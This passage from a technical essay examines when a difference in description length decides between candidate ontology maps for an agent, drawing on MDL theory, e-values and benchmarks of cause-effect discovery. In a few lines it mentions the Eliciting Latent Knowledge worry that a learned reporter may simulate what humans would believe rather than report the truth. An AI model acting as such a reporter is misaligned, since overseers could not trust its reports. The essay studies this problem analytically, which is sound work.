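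Restricting the class to linear maps avoids the triviality but requires an assumption about how networks encode information. Sutter and colleagues cite a large literature that relies on linear encoding, as well as recent evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. For the reporters in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a linear class could exclude the simulator of human belief, which has to perform inference, provided the predictor doesn't already contain a variable for what the human would believe. But it would also exclude the translator if the predictor stored the diamond's location non-linearly. The designer would then get a linear map that fits the training questions as well as it can, and couldn't tell from its short description that the right map was outside the class.

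## When a gap in bits is decisive

Li and Vitanyi, in *Philosophical Issues in Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive the two-part code from Bayes's rule by taking logarithms. For a hypothesis H and data D,

−log₂ P(H | D) = −log₂ P(D | H) − log₂ P(H) + log₂ P(D).

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis H minimizes the length of the data given H plus the length of H itself. Saving ten bits in either length lowers the total equally. But a theorem limits how often chance alone saves bits on the data, and no such theorem covers bits saved in stating a map.

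### Bits saved on the data

Suppose the data x come from a source that gives them probability P(x). The best code for that source describes x in −log₂ P(x) bits. Let a rival prefix code, fixed before anyone has seen the data, describe x in L(x) bits. If the rival saves at least k bits on x, then

P(x) ≤ 2^-k · 2^-L(x).

Summing both sides over all the data sets on which the rival saves at least k bits turns the left side into the probability of such a saving. The right side is at most 2^-k, because the terms 2^-L(x) sum to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. So a rival code saves k or more bits with probability at most 2^-k, which is the no-hypercompression inequality. For fair coin tosses, it reduces to a counting argument. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the example that the chance of compressing the tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a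 million.

In the corridor, suppose a designer tosses a fair coin on each visit to new cell 3 to classify it as old cell 2 or old cell 3. A code built for a designer who picks old cell 3 60% of the time may save a few bits by luck compared with a fair-coin code, but its chance of saving ten is below one in a thousand, however many visits there are. If the designer does pick old cell 3 60% of the time, this code saves about 0.029 bits per visit and reaches ten bits after roughly 345 visits.

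The rival code has to be fixed before anyone sees x, because a code written afterward could give x a one-bit codeword and save almost its entire length. If someone tries 1,000 codes and reports the best one, the bound on the probability of saving at least k bits by chance rises from 2^-k to 1,000 × 2^-k, so they need to save about ten more bits to get the same bound as with a single code.

### The same bits as odds and as bets

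If two hypotheses each give the data a definite probability, the difference between their code lengths is the base-2 logarithm of the Bayes factor, the ratio of those two probabilities. The statistician Harold Jeffreys graded Bayes factors in steps of half a power of ten, or about 1.7 bits, and called the evidence decisive above 100 to 1, which is 6.6 bits. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) notes that Jeffreys worked in base 10, Kass and Raftery in natural logarithms and Royall in base 2, and that all of them chose their cut-offs from subjective experience. It proposes another unit, a factor of 3.73, or 1.9 bits. By its calculation, a p-value of 0.005 leaves the null hypothesis with a probability of 4.8% if the two hypotheses started out equally likely. That is about 4.3 bits of evidence against the null, well short of the 6.6 bits Jeffreys called decisive.

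Bits saved on data can also be interpreted without a prior. If the source is P, the average of 2 to the power of the bits saved is at most 1, since P(x) cancels and leaves the sum of 2^-L(x). Statisticians call a non-negative quantity with this property an e-value. It behaves like the payoff of a bet against the hypothesis that P is the source. If the hypothesis is true, a gambler who stakes 1 can't expect to end up with more than 1, and has at most a 1% chance of ending up with 100 or more. A saving of about 6.6 bits therefore rejects the hypothesis at the 1% level. According to *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023), any reasonable test that lets a researcher choose the level after seeing the data has to reject when an e-value reaches 1 divided by the level.

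The two readings can differ when the hypothesis is a whole family of sources, such as a model with an unknown noise level. A Bayes factor then averages over the family, and *E-values* (2019) points out that the result need not be an e-value, because the guarantee can fail for some members. But Peter Grünwald and his colleagues show in *Safe Testing* (2019) that Jeffreys's Bayesian t-test, which has an unknown variance, does produce an e-value.

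### Why none of this covers the length of a map

The proof relies on data from a source, but each observation has the same probability under map A as under map B. The gap between the maps therefore comes entirely from the −log₂ P(H) term.

The inequality can't help choose between the maps themselves, even if the correct map is treated as a random draw from one code's distribution, because the gap in bits is evidence against a code only once the correct map is known. Suppose A has a one-bit program on machine U and a 30-bit program on V, and B has the reverse. If A is correct, the correct map is 29 bits shorter on U than on V, which would be strong evidence against V as a model of where correct maps come from. If B is correct, the evidence against U is just as strong.

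Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, state a condition of this kind for choosing hypotheses by total length. The data must be random relative to every hypothesis under consideration, and the hypotheses must be random relative to the universal prior. An agent with plenty of data can test the first requirement by looking for regularities that a hypothesis misses, but it can do little to check whether a single map is a typical draw from a prior.

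With answers from the designer, data could again decide the choice of map. If the designer gives the wrong answer once in a hundred times, one answer about new cell 3 provides log₂ 99, or 6.6 bits, of evidence. If the prior favored the wrong map by 40 bits, it would take about seven independent answers to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the right one. The questions would have to concern different cases, since the designer may repeat the same mistake if asked the same question seven times.

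### Telling cause from effect by length

Few experiments choose between two descriptions by length in cases where the right choice is known. The largest group is about cause and effect. The task is to work out from measurements which of two quantities affects the other, without changing either one. For example, the quantities might be the altitude and temperature of many weather stations.

The idea comes from Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf, who proposed the algorithmic Markov condition in 2010. It concerns strings x₁ to xₙ linked by arrows from causes to effects, such as a letter and two edited copies of it. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) states it as

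K(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ K(xⱼ | paⱼ*) + O(1),

where paⱼ* is the shortest program for the direct causes of xⱼ. In the example, the shortest description of all three documents consists of the letter followed by the edits that produce each copy. For two quantities X and Y, a related postulate is that the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that produces the effect contain no information about each other. If X causes Y, it follows that

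K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)) + O(1).

Choosing between two causal directions is close to choosing between two maps. Both directions describe the same joint distribution, so they predict the same data and differ only in description length. Those lengths depend on the reference machine up to an additive constant, so a small gap doesn't determine the direction here either. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) states explicitly that one selects a Turing machine first and then derives the causal statements from it.

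Marx and Vreeken (2017) replaced K with a computable code in *Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression*. Their method, SLOPE, fits Y as a function of X, choosing among linear, quadratic, cubic, exponential and reciprocal functions, and counts the bits needed to encode the function's parameters and the remaining errors. It then does the same for X as a function of Y and picks the direction that takes fewer total bits.

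Most of the bits in these codes describe the data. *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (Hlaváčková-Schindler and Marsela, 2025) gives a formula for LCUBE, a method that fits a smooth curve made of cubic pieces joined at points called knots. With 1,000 measurements and ten evenly spaced knots, stating the curve takes about 140 bits, while halving the average squared error saves 500 bits. So although the theory is about the length of the mechanism, the calculated gap depends mainly on which direction fits better within the chosen family of curves.

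### Accuracy and the size of the gap

Marx and Vreeken tested SLOPE on 98 real pairs from a Tübingen collection whose true directions are known. They ranked the pairs by the gap between the two directions, divided by the combined length of X and Y.

| Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|
| 32 with the largest gaps | 100% |
| 74 with the largest gaps | 90% |
| All 98 | 82.4% |

The collection gives some pairs less weight than others, and its weighted figures imply that SLOPE was right on about 61% of the 24 pairs with the smallest gaps, which is not much better than chance.

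The SLOPE paper uses the no-hypercompression inequality as a significance test. The test assumes that both directions are wrong and that the true code length lies halfway between them, so a gap of 2k bits has a probability of at most 2^-k. At a significance level of 0.001, a single pair then needs a gap of about 20 bits. After a correction for testing many pairs, 83 of the 98 gaps were significant. SLOPE got 9 of the other 15 pairs wrong. In a separate set of ten pairs from materials science, it made one error, on the only pair whose gap was not significant, at under five bits.

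But SLOPE was right on only 84.9% of the significant pairs. If 2^-k were the probability of choosing the wrong direction, it should have made almost no errors on 83 pairs at that level. The inequality limits the chance that data from one source compress much better under another code, and real measurements come from neither of SLOPE's two models. A big gap can show that the worse model is false without showing that the better one has the right causal direction. The code also uses a noise level estimated from the data without counting the bits needed to state it, so it doesn't quite meet the proof's requirement that the code be fixed in advance.

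Marx and Vreeken also found that ranking by p-value, which is based on the raw number of bits, gave slightly worse results than ranking by relative gap, and that the p-values depended more on sample size. Bits saved on data accumulate with every measurement, so a large sample produces a tiny p-value even if the difference in fit per measurement is small.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. In *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression*, Tran, Duong and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed list of functions with small neural networks. In the ideal case, their gap equals the log Bayes factor between the two directions. On their benchmarks, a measure that accounts for confidence was higher than plain accuracy, which they attribute to high confidence in correct calls and very low confidence in wrong ones.

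Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, reran 17 earlier methods on the Tübingen pairs and added their own, RDMDL. The last column of the table below averages a method's accuracy as one accepts more of its decisions, starting with the most confident. If the size of the gap carried no information, the two columns would be about equal.

| Method | Accuracy on all pairs | Average accuracy, most confident first |
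|---|---|---|
| SLOPE | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| RDMDL | 71.9% | 86.6% |
| LCUBE | 58.9% | 70.1% |
| bQCD, which codes by quantiles | 69.6% | 70.1% |
| GPI, a Bayesian method | 68.7% | 67.0% |

With SLOPE and RDMDL, a larger gap is a good sign that the decision is right, but with bQCD and GPI it is almost no evidence, though they are nearly as accurate overall. So we can't trust a gap of a given size without a track record for the particular code. The track records are also uncertain. SLOPE's accuracy is nine points lower than in 2017, perhaps partly because the collection or its weights have changed. On the measure in the last column, LCUBE scored 70.1% in the new run, against the 87% that Hlaváčková-Schindler and Marsela had reported.

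### Codes that reverse each other's verdicts

Brogueira and Figueiredo also ran the methods on artificial data, where the experimenter knows the direction because a program generated the effect from the cause. In the MN-U set, the program multiplies a function of the cause by random noise. CE-Multi mixes several ways of adding or multiplying by noise.

| Data set | SLOPE | RDMDL | LCUBE |
|---|---|---|---|
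| MN-U | 7% | 6% | 100% |
| CE-Multi | 88.7% | 89.3% | 33.1% |

On MN-U, SLOPE and LCUBE chose opposite directions for about 93 of the 100 pairs. Both are reasonable codes that fit curves by least squares and encode the errors as Gaussian noise, but they differ in the curves they allow and in how they count the bits for the cause. The code that does better on MN-U does worse than the other on CE-Multi, so neither is better in general.

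Agreement between two codes is also weak evidence that they are right. SLOPE and RDMDL agree on most of MN-U, but counting shows that both were wrong on at least 87 of the same pairs. SLOPE makes errors there even when its gap is large. In Brogueira and Figueiredo's test of how well its gap ranked the pairs, SLOPE scored 1.1%, where random guessing would score 50%.

According to a theorem for LCUBE, the ratio of its code length in the causal direction to its code length in the reverse direction tends to a limit of at most 1 as the sample grows. The theorem assumes that the noise shrinks in proportion as the sample grows, that the cause is uniformly distributed, and that the reverse direction needs at least as many parameters. CE-Multi evidently doesn't meet these assumptions, since LCUBE did worse than chance on it.

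The methods also disagree about how many bits the cause itself should take. LCUBE assumes that both variables take the same number. SLOPE uses only the resolution of the data, and Tran and colleagues use a standard Gaussian, which they admit may favor causes that look Gaussian. Brogueira and Figueiredo tested this part of the gap alone for four methods, and it ranked the real pairs with scores between 49.0% and 55.6%, where 50% is chance. Their own method estimates the number of bits from how finely the values must be divided to capture their distribution. That helped, but accuracy varied from 67.4% to 71.9% across four textbook rules for the width of the divisions.

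### Four conditions for maps

For maps, there are no data bits to fall back on, and nobody has a collection of world models with known correct maps on which to build up a track record. The results so far suggest four conditions under which one could still call a gap decisive:

- **Threshold.** On the reference machine U, the gap exceeds e(U,V) + e(V,U) for every machine V in a stated set.
- **Sign.** The same map is shorter under every code that the designer considers reasonable.
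- **Growth.** The gap keeps growing as the two models get larger.
- **Agreement.** Every map in the tied set ranks the available actions alike. The tied set contains all maps whose description length is within a chosen number of bits of the shortest.

Only the threshold condition comes with a proof. If it holds, the invariance theorem guarantees that the map that is shorter on U is also shorter on every machine in the set. The condition is not necessary, since two machines may rank the maps the same way even when the gap is much smaller. It is also hard to verify, because Chaitin's limit can make it impossible to prove that the other map has no short program.

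The sign condition is the easiest to check because it takes only a few codes and some arithmetic. It guarantees nothing about codes the designer didn't try, and MN-U shows that even two established codes can agree on a wrong answer.

A growing gap eventually meets the threshold condition, but only if the growth is in Kolmogorov complexity. The thousands of bits that the copying code adds in a long corridor don't count, because they come from an inefficient code.

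Agreement among the tied maps doesn't identify the right one, but an agent that only has to act doesn't need to choose between them if one action is best under every map. The maps can rank the other actions differently.

All but the agreement condition can also hold for the wrong map, such as the simulator of human belief in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

### Maps A and B under both goals

The threshold, sign and growth conditions don't mention the goal, so a single check covers every goal. A and B fail all of them.

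The largest gap between A and B in any of the worked codes for the five-cell corridor is 4.3 bits, far below the length of an ordinary interpreter. If the set of machines contains both U and the copy of U that reverses corridor maps, no gap between A and B can pass the threshold, because the shorter map on one machine is the longer map on the other.

The sign of the gap depends on which end of the corridor the copying rule starts numbering cells from. The gap in Kolmogorov complexity also does not grow with the corridor's length, because the short reversing routine limits it.

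Whether A and B meet the agreement condition depends on the goal.

| Goal | Best under A | Best under B |
|---|---|---|
| Be in old cell 4 | Stand at the right end (1 per step) | Stand at the right end (1 per step) |
| Be in old cell 3 | Walk between new cells 3 and 4, or 4 and 5 (0.5) | Walk between new cells 3 and 4 (1) |
| Old cell 3 is worth 1, the left end 0.7 | Stand at the left end (0.7) | Walk between new cells 3 and 4 (1) |

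For de Blanc's original goal, "be in old cell 4", the agent can ignore the tie. For "be in old cell 3", the two maps rank some actions differently. Walking between new cells 4 and 5 is better than walking between 2 and 3 under A, but the two are equally good under B. Still, walking between new cells 3 and 4 is a best action under both maps, so the agent doesn't have to choose a map. The tie matters only when the goal includes an alternative whose value lies between those the two maps give, such as the left end at 0.7.

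A and B are only two of the possible maps, so the agent also needs to know how wide a tied set to allow. Suppose the code states each map as a lookup table and then lists corrections. Each of the 1,024 maps from five cells to four takes ten bits to state, so their code lengths differ only in the corrections. Leaving aside the few bits that give the number of errors, the shortest list takes 8.2 bits, for (1,2,3,4,4) and its mirror image. The lists for A and B each take 8.7 bits.

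For the goal "be in old cell 4", standing at the right end stops being a best action only under a map that sends new cell 5 to an old cell other than 4 and sends another new cell to old cell 4. Checking the cases shows that any such map gets at least three transitions and two observations wrong. The shortest corrections for such a map take 17.0 bits, as with (1,2,3,4,3). So if the tied set includes every map within eight bits of the shortest, the agent can still go to the right end without choosing among them. At nine bits, the tied set includes a map under which standing at the right end is not a best action.

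### How wide the tied set can be

The safe width for the corridor is eight bits, far less than the constants that separate ordinary machines. If the designer widened the tied set to 500 bits, it would contain all 1,024 maps, including the one that reverses the corridor and sends the agent to the left end. Nothing about the corridor would then be settled, even for the goal on which A and B agree.

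Larger models have the same problem. With a million new states and 100 old ones, changing a well-fitting rule φ at one arbitrary state takes about 27 bits. If the code also checks every transition, a state with two ways in and two ways out may add four wrong transitions at about 27 bits each, for a total of roughly 140 bits. Once the tied set is wider than that, then for almost any new state it contains a map that sends that state to the old state with the highest utility. If the agent can reach several such states and stay there, each one is the best destination under some map in the tied set, so the maps disagree about where the agent should go. Restricting the class of maps can prevent this. For example, the class that merges one pair of neighbouring cells has only four maps for the corridor, and all four send new cell 5 to old cell 4. The agreement then comes from the designer's choice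 of class rather than from a measured gap in bits.

The threshold condition has a related weakness, because somebody has to choose the set of machines. Two designers who start from different machines can each choose a reasonable set and reach opposite verdicts, as the earlier example of short compilers showed. Stating the set at least lets others see what the verdict depends on and how sensitive it is. If the set contains only Tromp's language and Brainfuck, a gap of 2,000 bits might pass with the 829-bit Brainfuck interpreter, depending on the length of the interpreter in the other direction. If the set also includes LambdaLisp's language, the same gap no longer passes on the known interpreters.

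Typical disagreements may be much smaller than these thresholds, so a designer has some reason to rely on the sign condition in practice. But nobody has measured how often ordinary languages disagree about maps, and the experiments on cause and effect show that ordinary codes can disagree about nearly every case in a data set. A cautious designer will therefore set a large threshold, which leaves most pairs of maps tied. When a tie affects what the agent should do, the agent can average over the tied maps, ask its designer, or choose an action that is acceptable under all of them.
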